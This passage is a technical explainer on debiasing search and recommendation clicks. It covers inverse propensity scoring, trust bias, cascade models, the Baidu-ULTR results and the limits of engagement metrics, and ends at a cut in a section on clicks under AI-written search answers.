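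Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis admit that the width of the curves has a weak theoretical basis. The training objective is highest when each curve collapses to a single point, so the width depends partly on when training stops and on an optional penalty for overconfidence. There is also no objective test of whether a curve has the right width, and they judged the position curves by eye.

The model's assumption that all the curves are independent creates another problem. In the original log, B's click rate of 0.15 in second place could come from an examination probability of 0.5 and an attractiveness of 0.30, or from 0.75 and 0.20. Independent curves that cover both possibilities also cover 0.5 with 0.20 and 0.75 with 0.30, which predict click rates of 0.10 and 0.225. As the log grows, the clicks rule out those combinations, and training favours narrow curves around one of the valid pairs. That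 pair may be the wrong one, so the model could become more confident without becoming more accurate. The simulation did not test this case, because its rankings varied at random and items changed places. An analyst using the model on a real log would still have to check separately whether the positions are linked.

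## Does correcting clicks produce better rankers?

A search engine that trains its ranker on raw clicks can preserve its mistakes. Suppose the position-based model is right about the loose-tap example, so attention halves with each place and C is twice as attractive as A. The engine starts with the order A, B, C and logs click rates of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. A ranker trained on this log scores A highest and C lowest, so it shows the same order again. The next log has the same click rates, so collecting more clicks only makes the wrong order look more certain.

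Any of the six possible starting orders would survive in the same way, because no result ever gets a higher click rate than the one above it (though two of the orders produce a tie). The order C, B, A would get a third more clicks, but nothing in the log would lead the engine to try it. A new page can also get stuck. If a page with an attractiveness of 0.50 starts in fourth place, where one user in eight looks, its click rate is about 0.06. That is below C's 0.10, so the new page stays at the bottom even though it is the most attractive of the four.

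Large differences in quality can still break the loop. With these numbers, the second result overtakes the first if it is more than twice as attractive. But the loop can also spread to queries the engine has never seen. If the old ranker favoured long pages, they got the visible positions and therefore the clicks, so a new ranker will learn that length predicts clicks. Oosterhuis writes in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* that high click rates are "often more indicative of how an item was displayed than its relevance".

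### Dividing by the chance of examination

Inverse propensity scoring counts a click for more if it came from a place where few people look. The propensity is the probability that the user examined the item, which is θ_k in the position-based model. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, took the method from causal inference and used it to train rankers on clicks. A click at position k counts as 1/θ_k clicks, so the estimated attractiveness of an item after N impressions is:

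estimate of a_d = (1/N) × the sum of c_i / θ_k(i) over all N impressions

Here c_i is 1 if the user clicked on impression i and 0 otherwise, and k(i) is the item's position on that occasion. The proof that the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals the true attractiveness, takes one line:

E[c_i / θ_k] = P(click) / θ_k = (θ_k × a_d) / θ_k = a_d

Each term has the same expected value regardless of where the item appeared, so their average has that expected value too. The proof requires that users follow the position-based model, that the analyst has the right values of θ, and that θ is above zero wherever the item appeared.

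An earlier section used this same division to estimate the attractiveness of A, B and C. Joachims and colleagues trained a ranker without estimating any single item's attractiveness. They scored a ranking by summing the ranks of the relevant results, so lower is better. Each logged click adds to this score the clicked item's rank in the new order, divided by θ for the position where the user clicked it.

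| Order | Total from raw clicks | Total from weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 800 | 2,000 |
| C, B, A | 1,000 | 1,600 |

The raw click counts of 200, 150 and 100 favour the old order, but weighting changes them to 200, 300 and 400, which favours the reverse. Training searches for a scoring formula that minimizes the weighted total over all the queries in the log. No query has to occur twice, so the method also works for email search, where each person's collection of messages is different. Unclicked results add nothing to the total, so the analyst doesn't have to decide which of them users rejected.

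Mistaken clicks do little harm if users make them at the same rate everywhere. Joachims and colleagues prove that if users click examined but irrelevant results at a constant rate, the extra clicks add the same expected amount to every ranking's total, so the best ranking stays the same.

### The price of a large weight

The weighted click c/θ equals 1/θ with probability θ × a and is otherwise 0. Its variance is therefore:

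variance per impression = a/θ − a²

A search engine can correct for position bias by dividing each click by the probability that a user examines the result's position, but this makes the estimates noisier where fewer users look. For a result with an attractiveness of 0.4, meaning that 40% of the users who examine it click, the variance per impression is 0.24 when everyone examines the position, 1.44 when a quarter of users do, and 3.84 when one in ten does. To estimate attractiveness equally well, the engine therefore needs six times as many impressions when a quarter of users examine the position as when everyone does, and 16 times as many when one in ten does.

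Engineers usually limit the variance by clipping, which replaces any θ below a chosen floor with the floor. With a floor of 0.5, each of C's clicks counts as two instead of four. The variance falls from 1.44 to 0.36, but the estimate converges to 0.20 instead of 0.40. The clipped estimate has a lower mean squared error only with fewer than 27 impressions.

Clipping deliberately reintroduces some of the bias that the weights are meant to remove. Oosterhuis calls it the most important reason "unbiased" methods are rarely unbiased in practice, ahead of wrong models and inaccurate propensities. He is surprised that so many papers emphasize a proof of unbiasedness and then test a clipped version.

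Another way to reduce the variance is to predict each item's relevance with a model and correct the prediction with the weighted clicks. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) describes such a "doubly robust" estimator, which Oosterhuis developed, and reports that it needs less data than weighting alone to reach the same ranking performance. The same work describes a version of inverse propensity scoring for items that appear on the page only some of the time. This version divides each click by the item's average chance of examination over all the rankings the engine might have shown. If that average is zero, the item has no clicks to weight and the guarantee fails.

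### Measuring θ with swaps

The most direct way to measure θ is to swap the top result with the one at position k in a small random share of searches. As in the earlier example of moving B, a swapped result's click rate at position k divided by its click rate at position 1 gives θ_k/θ_1. Training needs only these ratios, because multiplying every θ by the same constant doesn't change which ranking is best.

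The engine could instead shuffle the whole top of the list. Each place would then hold results of the same average quality, so its click rate would be proportional to θ. But shuffling gives some users a random ranking, and Joachims and colleagues preferred swaps because they harm fewer searches.

*Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2019) estimates position bias without special experiments. Companies often test several rankers at once, and different rankers put the same page in different positions. If the company assigns users to rankers at random, the analyst can treat these differences as swaps that have already happened.

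### The first tests

Joachims and colleagues began with simulated clicks on pages that experts had graded for a Yahoo competition. A "production" ranker, trained on 1% of the graded data, decided the order in which simulated users saw the pages. They set θ at rank k to 1/k, so one simulated user in ten examined the tenth result, and added enough noise that about a third of all clicks fell on irrelevant pages.

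As the number of clicks grew, the ranker trained on weighted clicks approached the quality of one trained on all the expert grades. The ranker trained on raw clicks hardly improved, because extra data cannot remove a systematic error. With little data, however, raw clicks gave better results than clicks with unclipped weights, which is consistent with the variance formula.

The simulation also tested wrong values of θ. Overestimating small propensities still gave better rankings than no correction. Underestimating them could be harmful, since it gives too much weight to a few clicks low on the page.

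The researchers then tried the method on a working search engine for scientific articles, which used a hand-tuned scoring formula. They estimated the propensities from seven days of swaps and collected about 7,200 clicks over 21 days of ordinary use. To compare two rankers, they mixed the results of both into one list and recorded which ranker's results people clicked.

| Opponent of the ranker trained on weighted clicks | Wins | Losses | Ties |
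|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned production ranker | 87 | 48 | 83 |
| Ranker trained on raw clicks | 95 | 60 | 102 |

Chance alone would rarely produce differences this large (p = 0.001 and p = 0.006). The second comparison is better evidence for the correction because the two rankers learned from the same log and differed only in the weights. However, the test covered only one small engine, and it measured clicks, so it cannot show whether people were more satisfied with the articles they opened.

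### Why division cannot remove trust bias

Inverse propensity scoring assumes that position affects clicks only through examination. Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, dropped that assumption. Their model separates an item's relevance r, the chance that it is what the user wants, from how relevant it seems at a given position:

P(click) = θ_k × [ε⁺_k × r + ε⁻_k × (1 − r)]

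Here ε⁺_k is the chance that a user who examines a relevant item at position k clicks it, and ε⁻_k is the same chance for an irrelevant item. Trust bias makes ε⁻_k larger near the top. Collecting the terms gives a straight line that need not pass through zero, which mathematicians call an affine function:

P(click) = α_k × r + β_k, where α_k = θ_k × (ε⁺_k − ε⁻_k) and β_k = θ_k × ε⁻_k

Suppose all users examine the item in first place and half examine the item in second. Users who examine a relevant item always click it, but they also click 40% of irrelevant items in first place and 10% in second.

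| Item | Click rate in first place | Click rate in second place | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly irrelevant (r = 0) | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 |
| Certainly relevant (r = 1) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2 |

For division alone to make the two places comparable, the first-place divisor would have to be eight times as large as the second-place divisor for irrelevant items, but only twice as large for relevant ones. The analyst doesn't know which items are relevant, so no single pair of divisors works. Division preserves the right order only if β_k/α_k is the same at every position, which is why constant noise was harmless.

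The error can reverse a ranking. A page with a relevance of 0.2 in first place gets a click rate of 0.52, and a page with a relevance of 0.4 in second place gets 0.23. Dividing by θ gives 0.52 and 0.46, so the worse page stays on top. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) proves that weighting alone cannot remove trust bias and proposes subtracting before dividing:

estimate of r = the average of (c_i − β_k) / α_k

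This gives the correct values, (0.52 − 0.40)/0.60 = 0.2 and (0.23 − 0.05)/0.45 = 0.4. Missing clicks now count as evidence too. An unclicked impression contributes −0.67 in first place but only −0.11 in second, because a page that people ignore even at the top is probably not what they want.

Agarwal and colleagues had used a simpler correction, which multiplies each click's weight by ε⁺_k/(ε⁺_k + ε⁻_k). This reduces the error but doesn't remove it. In the example, an irrelevant page in first place would score 0.29, still higher than the 0.25 for a page in second place with a relevance of 0.2.

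The researchers estimated the model from search logs for Gmail and Google Drive. Users who examined a relevant item were almost equally likely to click it in all five positions, but those who examined an irrelevant item were much more likely to click it near the top. Swaps measure only the combined effect of trust and attention, so the researchers had to fit a click model to estimate these probabilities. The correction therefore depends on how well that model separates trust from attention.

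In live tests on Gmail, with about 100 million queries for each ranker, the trust correction raised the share of searches with a click by 0.33% (plus or minus 0.28%) over a ranker whose propensities came from random swaps. A ranker with ordinary propensities, also estimated by fitting a model to the log, gained 0.26% (plus or minus 0.40%) over the same baseline. Since the two fitted versions performed about equally well, the test doesn't establish that modelling trust caused the gain.

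### When users follow the cascade

In the cascade model, the chance that someone examines a result depends on what happened above it. Vardasbi, de Rijke and Markov (2020), in *Cascade Model-based Propensity Estimation for Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, derived propensities for three models of this family. For the dependent click model, in which a user who clicks at position i returns to the list with probability λ_i, the formula is:

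P(examined position j, given the clicks above) = the product of λ_i over the clicked positions i above j

If half of users return to the results after each click, a click on the third result gets a weight of 1 when the user clicked nothing above it, 2 after one earlier click and 4 after two. Position-based weighting would give it a weight of 4 in every case. It would therefore promote the third result by overcounting clicks from users who, under this model, were certain to reach it.

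The formula works only if some users return to the results after each click. In the strict cascade model nobody does, so results below a click have a propensity of zero. The analyst can still average over many searches for the same query. In the original log, 650 of 1,000 people reached C, and dividing its 100 clicks by 0.65 gives about 154 per 1,000 people, which matches the cascade estimate of 0.154. But this works only for queries that repeat, so one advantage of propensity weighting is lost.

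Vardasbi and colleagues simulated clicks from cascade and position-based models and trained rankers using correction weights based on each. Even weights based on the wrong model gave better rankings than raw clicks in every setting. Weights based on the model that generated the clicks gave the best rankings.

That comparison favored the cascade weights because the researchers supplied the true values of λ. When they estimated λ from the clicks, the cascade weights did worse than position-based weights in one of the six cascade settings and showed no significant advantage in another.

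In practice, an engineer would also have to choose between the two models. The researchers tried choosing whichever predicted the clicks better, but the result depended on how they converted the ranker's scores into probabilities. One conversion always led them to the cascade model, another always led them to the position-based model, and only a third conversion led them to the correct model in both cases.

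### Clicks that no weighting can correct

Oosterhuis asked what kinds of click behaviour this whole family of methods could ever handle. The methods replace each click with one number, f₁, and each missing click with another, f₀, then take the average. The two numbers can depend on how the engine displayed the item but not on its relevance, which is what the analyst is trying to find. If the chance of a click is p, the expected value is:

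p × f₁ + (1 − p) × f₀ = f₀ + p × (f₁ − f₀)

When the engine always shows an item in the same way, the estimator's expected value is an affine (straight-line) function of the click probability p. The estimator can therefore be unbiased only if p is an affine function of the item's relevance.

The cascade model passes this test because an item's chance of being examined depends on the items above it, not on its own relevance. A model in which items compete for clicks fails it. Suppose each user looks at everything and picks one item, with probability proportional to its relevance, and the competing items have a total relevance of 0.5. An item with a relevance of 0.25 gets a third of the choices, one with 0.5 gets half, and one with 1 gets two thirds. The second increase in relevance is twice the first but adds the same number of clicks. Picking one film from a screen of films is closer to this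 case than to the position-based model.

Fitting a full click model avoids this limit but has the identifiability problem. Oosterhuis also showed that a popular method for correcting position bias, called pairwise debiasing, rests on an assumption that can hold only if there is no position bias. The method assumes that at each position the chance of a click is a constant times r, and the chance of no click is another constant times 1 − r. The two chances must add up to 1 for items of different relevance, which is possible only if both constants are 1, so position has no effect on clicks. Oosterhuis recommends calling the field "debiased" or "click-based" learning to rank instead of "unbiased".

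### What happened on Baidu's logs

Simulated users agree with the experts by design, apart from noise, and usually behave as the correction assumes. The Baidu-ULTR dataset has real clicks and separate expert grades, so researchers can use it to check whether real users do the same. Zou and colleagues, who created the dataset, reported in 2022 that four standard corrections did no better overall than training on raw clicks.

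Hager and colleagues had reasons to doubt that result. A random ordering of the test pages scored higher than every model in the original comparison. The propensities came from a software library instead of Baidu's log, and two placeholder texts accounted for more than a fifth of the documents. They cleaned the data, estimated θ again and trained new rankers on about 1.8 million searches. Their four methods of estimating θ gave fairly similar results, which showed that the clicks had a strong position bias to correct.

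The table gives results for rankers that used the researchers' own language-model features. The score adds up the expert grades of the top ten results, giving less weight to lower-ranked ones. A higher score is better, as is a lower click prediction error.

| How the ranker learned | Correction | Score on expert grades | Click prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One result at a time | None | 7.546 | 0.221 |
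| One result at a time | Two-tower model | 7.639 | 0.213 |
| One result at a time | Inverse propensity scoring | 7.436 | 0.214 |
| Whole list at once | None | 7.844 | Not applicable |
| Whole list at once | Inverse propensity scoring | 7.885 | Not applicable |
| Whole list at once | Ranker and propensities learned together | 7.890 | Not applicable |
| Pairs, with priority to the top of the list | None | 8.233 | Not applicable |
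| Pairs, with priority to the top of the list | Pairwise debiasing | 8.216 | Not applicable |
| No training (BM25) | None | 9.544 | Not applicable |

Corrections improved click prediction but changed the expert score by about 0.1 at most, and sometimes lowered it. Changing how the ranker learned, without any correction, raised the score by almost 0.7. BM25, a decades-old formula that scores pages by how well their words match the query, beat every ranker trained on clicks, including those that received the BM25 score as an input.

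The researchers also trained six language models from scratch, one for each combination of learning method and correction. The two-tower correction raised the score from 7.251 to 7.456, but inverse propensity scoring lowered it to 6.296. The best of the six models learned from whole lists of raw clicks and scored 8.478.

This may be partly because the expert test measures a different skill. Baidu's users clicked on results from the top ten, while the graded pages came from the top 1,000 candidates and probably included many much worse ones. Clicks on good pages give a ranker little practice in rejecting bad ones, a task word matching does well. Only 12.7% of the graded queries appeared in the training data. Users and experts may also want different things. These differences would explain BM25's success better than they explain why correction added so little, since they affect corrected and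 uncorrected rankers alike.

Correction may have had little effect because Baidu's old ranker was already good. If it put the best pages on top, position bias would push raw clicks towards the right order. In the example of the loose tap, an engine that starts with C, B, A logs click rates of 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05, which exaggerate the differences between the pages but rank them correctly. Weighting these clicks adds variance without changing the order. Hager and colleagues noticed that the rankers with high expert scores tended to agree with Baidu's original order, which fits this explanation. The simulations left much more room for improvement, because Joachims and colleagues trained their production ranker on 1% of the graded data and Vardasbi and colleagues trained theirs on only 50 queries.

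The Baidu results are therefore strong evidence that these corrections do little to bring rankers closer to expert judgement on this dataset. They are weaker evidence about whether correction helps users, because nobody showed the new rankings to Baidu's users. In live tests, correction clearly helped on a small search engine with a hand-tuned ranker, but helped only slightly, if at all, on Gmail.

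### Propensities for each query and user

Much of the work since 2025 replaces the single θ for each position with a more detailed model. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) lets propensities vary by query, and *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (Niu, Yan and Wen, 2025) lets them vary by user.

Dividing click rates by an average θ can give the wrong attractiveness when patient readers also have different tastes. Suppose half of users are patient and examine third place 45% of the time, while the rest examine it 5% of the time, so the average is 25%. If a long repair guide attracts 60% of patient users and 20% of the others, its true average attractiveness is 0.40. Its click rate in third place is 0.14, and dividing by 0.25 gives 0.56. Separate weights for the two groups would give 0.40, but each click by an impatient user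 would count 20 times, so a few such clicks could change the estimate a lot. Niu and colleagues propose an estimator that they prove to be unbiased under mild assumptions and less variable than one that weights each user's impression separately.

*A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) objects to combining attention, trust and every other influence into a single propensity, because the analyst then cannot correct for several of them together. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) tests a different approach to position bias on simulated clicks and the Baidu log. That paper and the query-level study both judge success on Baidu by the expert grades, so the doubts about that measure apply to them too.

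Without expert grades or a live test, a new ranking can be evaluated by estimating from the old log how users would have responded to it. This is difficult when the old engine always showed the same order, because the log contains no responses to other orders. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) proposes a method for this case that relies on estimated click probabilities. For comparison, its synthetic experiments include a version that uses the true probabilities, which no real log can supply.

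## What do engagement-trained recommenders still get wrong after position is corrected for?

If an engineer removed position bias completely, a recommender's scores would match the true attractiveness of every item. The recommender would then favour whatever people are most likely to click once they have seen it, which includes clickbait. Its makers choose titles and thumbnails to attract clicks, and the content may be worth little. In click-model terms, clickbait has high attractiveness and low satisfaction, like page X in the tap example, which satisfied only one in five of the people who clicked it.

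Correcting for position can make the results worse. Suppose Y, the dull but complete repair guide, is in first place, where everyone looks, and X is in third, where a quarter of people look. Y's click rate is 0.30 and X's is 0.125, so a ranker trained on raw clicks keeps Y on top. Dividing each rate by the chance that someone looks at that position gives 0.30 for Y and 0.50 for X, so the two swap places. Both estimates of how often people click a result they look at are exactly right, but the swap reduces the number of clicks that satisfy someone from 265 per 1,000 searches to 160.

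Clickbait can also pass a company's own tests. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence from a workshop of platform staff and academics. In one experiment, Facebook removed some of the usual quality terms from the feed ranking for a random group of users. Removing the terms for clickbait and for pages that exist to show advertisements had the biggest effect. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, so a one-month experiment would have favoured the clickbait. After two years they were less active than other users.

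### What it means when someone stops

Chapelle and Zhang's search model counts a click followed by no further activity as a probable success, but a feed trained to maximize time spent counts it as a failure, because a user who leaves adds no more time.

Suppose viewers close a video app 10% of the time after an ordinary video and 30% of the time after a short guide to fixing a tap. The simplest search model, which assumes the last item satisfied the user, would rate the guide three times as satisfying as an ordinary video. But viewers watch an average of nine more videos after an ordinary one and only seven more after the guide, so a ranker that maximizes viewing would show the guide less often. Either conclusion could be right, because the log doesn't record whether viewers left to fix the tap or because the guide bored them.

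Viewers also leave for reasons unrelated to the video, such as their bus arriving. If these interruptions are random, they end sessions after good and bad videos alike and don't change the order of the estimates. But if people watch a news video on the way to work, many sessions will end on it because the journey is over. The search model would then overrate the video, and the time-based ranker would underrate it.

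Time spent on a single video is also ambiguous. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), a paper on YouTube Shorts, points out that even a short watch may mean the viewer was quickly satisfied.

More activity can be a bad sign in search too. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, describe an experiment in which Bing deliberately made its results less relevant. Users put more effort into refining their queries, and then gradually came back less often. To interpret a stop or a continuation, an analyst needs some evidence of what the person wanted. (Makers of chat assistants face the same problem when a user sends another message, as the section on chat assistants explains.)

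### Impulse and considered choice

People may keep watching when they want to stop, so even a correct reading of why they continue may not reveal what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare it to eating crisps at a party, where a host who refills the empty bowl may not be helping the guest. The company in their model wants to make users happy, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour.

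The model divides each user into an impulsive side, which reacts to the current video, and a considered side, which looks ahead. A visit goes as follows:

1. The considered side decides whether to open the app, allowing for the time it expects to waste there.
2. Each video is worth v on average to the considered side while it still wants to watch. Each video also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time.
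3. After each video, the considered side still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to it but still cost W.
4. After each video, impulse carries the user straight on to the next with probability p. Otherwise the considered side chooses, and it leaves if it has had enough.

A session therefore has a wanted part and, if impulse takes over, an unwanted part. If the user opens the app at all, the averages are:

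videos watched = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

welfare = (v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

The second term increases the number of videos but reduces welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. The table uses v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.50 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
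| Holds considered interest for longer | 0.86 | 0.50 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| More moreish still | 0.80 | 0.83 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

An experiment that measured session length would show the same gain for the second and third feeds, from six videos to eight, even though one raises welfare by half and the other halves it. If the company kept increasing p, sessions would grow to ten videos, and then the user would stop opening the app because a visit would do more harm than good. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey".

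Moreish content isn't always bad for people. Suppose more gripping videos are also more valuable, so v = 2 + p, with q still at 0.80. Welfare then rises from 5 at p = 0 to about 6.5 at p = 0.55, where sessions average 6.2 videos. Beyond that point sessions keep getting longer but welfare falls, reaching zero when sessions average about 14.5 videos. A team that used engagement to judge its experiments would be right to raise p at first, but would keep raising it after this had begun to reduce welfare.

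Engagement can also mislead when people aren't acting on impulse. People may have good reasons to keep watching a long series of instructional videos, but one short video that did the job would have been better. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement is a nearly ideal guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value.

Users in this model watch every video that the app plays, so knowing exactly where they looked would not help. A company could learn more by inserting suggested breaks. People who still want to watch will continue after a break, while those watching only on impulse get a chance to leave. If many people suddenly leave at a break, that suggests p is high.

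The model is theoretical and does not estimate p for any actual service. It leaves out habits that build up over time, and it counts only the considered side's preferences as the user's real ones. That last choice is contestable, because people who reflect on an experience may also misjudge how much they enjoyed it.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) compares what Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that the ranking would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The second set controls for users' choices of whom to follow. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions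 about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The table shows how the tweets in the engagement-based feed differed from those in the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Reader's opinion of their own political opponents | −0.17 |
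| Reader wants to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Users said they slightly preferred the tweets in the engagement-based feed overall, but they preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based feed, so the feed that kept people on the site longer also showed them political tweets they liked less.

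Milli and colleagues did not fit a click model or measure how position affected engagement, so their audit can't show how much of the difference, if any, came from position bias in Twitter's training data. It does show a problem that position correction was not designed to fix. Better correction would help Twitter predict more accurately which tweets people reply to when they see them, and an infuriating tweet may correctly score high on that measure.

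The audit also captured only one moment and the top ten tweets in each feed, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. But a later field experiment found a similar pattern with an algorithm the researchers built themselves. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how they randomly assigned 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky to different feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. Compared with a chronological feed, engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Users given a third feed, which reduced the influence of extreme and very frequent posters, enjoyed Bluesky more after the election than users given engagement ranking.

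Ranking by stated preferences has its own bias. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by whether the user wanted more like them, the feed became less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce, though, because the pool was very small and half of it came from the engagement-based feed.

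Users also don't always enjoy a feed that researchers consider healthier. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings of Facebook, Reddit and X feeds over six months. The 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that either applied one of these rankings or left their feeds unchanged. The alternative rankings reduced hostility between political parties by about 0.03 standard deviations, but users reported somewhat worse experiences. Daily use fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit and rose slightly on X.

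### Viewing time

Optimizing for viewing time is the obvious remedy for clickbait, because people who feel cheated tend to leave early. YouTube originally ranked videos to get as many clicks as possible, but in 2012 it began to aim for watch time as well. According to Cunningham and colleagues, clicks fell at first, but retention (how much people keep coming back) rose in the long run. Viewing time helps much less with moreish videos, which people keep watching after they have stopped benefiting.

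Watch time also depends on the length of the video. Suppose someone watches all of a 20-second clip and 40 seconds of a four-minute one. The longer video ranks higher by watch time, with twice as much, but lower by share completed, at 17% against 100%. *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025), a paper from TikTok's owner ByteDance, instead compares each watch time with the usual range for similar users and videos.

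Chang and colleagues took a related approach for YouTube Shorts, using a design similar to a two-tower model. One part predicts behaviour from the video's length, the user's habits and the session. The other part explains the remaining behaviour, using likes, dislikes and survey answers as well as viewing, and YouTube ranks videos by this second part. In a 14-day test, the new system raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%.

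This design can also remove real preferences. If people prefer long videos, the first part will absorb some of that preference as if it were a distortion. The same problem arises when position and relevance are correlated in a click log.

### Surveys

A service can ask people what interests them instead of guessing from their behaviour. Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers of its Reels videos how well the last video matched their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that when the company's earlier rules identified a video as a match, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In a test with more than 10 million users, using the model's predictions in ranking increased high survey ratings by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction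 via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that satisfaction and watch time also both rose in a seven-day test on another short-video service.

The main bias comes from who answers the survey. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) measures it for customer support, using a model that predicts satisfaction from the transcript whether or not the customer returned a survey. The 537 sessions with a survey had an average predicted score of 3.62, and the 8,343 without one averaged 2.91. The average across all sessions was about 2.95, so relying on the 6% who answered would have made customers look much happier than they were. The bias may run the other way in a video feed, where annoyed viewers might be more likely to reply.

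Companies can correct for this much as they correct for position, by giving more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom respond. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) weighted answers from users of a large social media platform by age, region, activity and length of membership. Such weights cannot correct for a difference in satisfaction between responders and non-responders who are alike in all these respects.

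The wording of the question also matters. Cunningham and colleagues report that "worth your time" is a low bar that barely separates good posts from very good ones. Bakhshi and colleagues tested that question, one about interests, and a third asking how likely people were to return for more posts like this one. Only the third improved predictions of who came back the next day, raising accuracy from 78% to 83%. When the company used predicted answers to the third question in ranking for 14 days, sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, but "not interested" reports fell by 2.6%.

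Asking users whether they expect to return is naturally a good way to predict whether they will, which is useful to the company. But users can expect to return to a feed they would rather give up.

Longer interviews can draw out such wishes. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants were interviewed about what they wanted. They preferred a feed based on the interview 48% of the time and the baseline feed 29% of the time.

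### Retention

Retention is in one respect a better signal than session length, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' model impulse can prolong a visit but only the user's deliberate judgment can begin one. Still, a return shows only that a visit was worth more than the alternative, not how much more. In the table above, the user keeps coming back whether welfare is 6 or 2.

Differences between users make retention more informative. Someone with better things to do, for whom W is 1.5 instead of 1, would open the original feed but not the more moreish one, where p = 0.75. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, the company has reason to suspect it is making its content more moreish. Notifications and links from friends weaken this test, because they can bring people back without a considered decision.

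Retention is also hard to learn from. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) explains that return visits are sparse and delayed, and that any one recommendation is only partly responsible for them. Most experiments last less than a month, but Sigerson and colleagues report that a change in ranking can take about that long to produce even half of its long-run effect on daily users of social media.

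Engineers therefore look for earlier signs. Pinterest, where people save pictures and links, trained a recommender to predict which saved items users would revisit. According to *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), clicks on revisited items rose by 0.95% to 1.42% in a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group. Revisiting a recipe is better evidence of its value than saving it, but this signal misses anything people needed only once.

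### The case for engagement data

None of these remedies could easily replace engagement data. Bakhshi and colleagues collected 63,708 answers to their question about returning, while the VK log contains billions of impressions. Companies can't survey every user about every video, so they train models to predict the missing answers, and those models rely heavily on engagement. Meta's survey model, for example, takes the main ranking system's predictions of users' behaviour as inputs.

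Engagement ranking also seems to give people something they come back for. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that users with chronological feeds spent less time on the platform and returned less often, and that the difference lasted for months or years. Longer sessions alone could be due to impulse, but more frequent returns are harder to explain that way. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of engagement ranking, because the companies' normal rankings also included quality scores.

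Short experiments also usually get the direction of a long-term effect right. Sigerson and colleagues gathered the views of 26 experts, who largely agreed that an effect seldom changes from positive to negative over time. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Both decisions rely on the company's own measures, so their agreement is only indirect evidence about welfare.

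The exceptions often involve changes to content quality. After YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. When Facebook began sending people only relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first, but after a year they spent more than the control group.

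## What do clicks mean when a search engine writes the answer?

Many search engines now show a short answer above their list of links, as Google does with AI Overviews. A language model writes the answer from pages the engine has retrieved, and links in or beside the text cite some of those pages. Click models describe how people choose from a list, and many of their assumptions about lists do not hold for a paragraph.

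Suppose the engine answers the earlier search for a loose bathroom tap with three steps: turn off the water under the sink, prise off the cap and tighten the nut beneath it. It took the first step from result B and the other two from result C, and it cites both.

### From a list to a paragraph

Click models treat a page as a set of separate items, each with its own attractiveness. This suits a list of links, where each result has its own title and extract. In the written answer, the reader judges B's advice and C's advice together, and the appeal of a cited link depends on how much of the source the answer has already used. If the answer repeats C's method in full, few readers need to open C, so the most useful source may get the fewest clicks.

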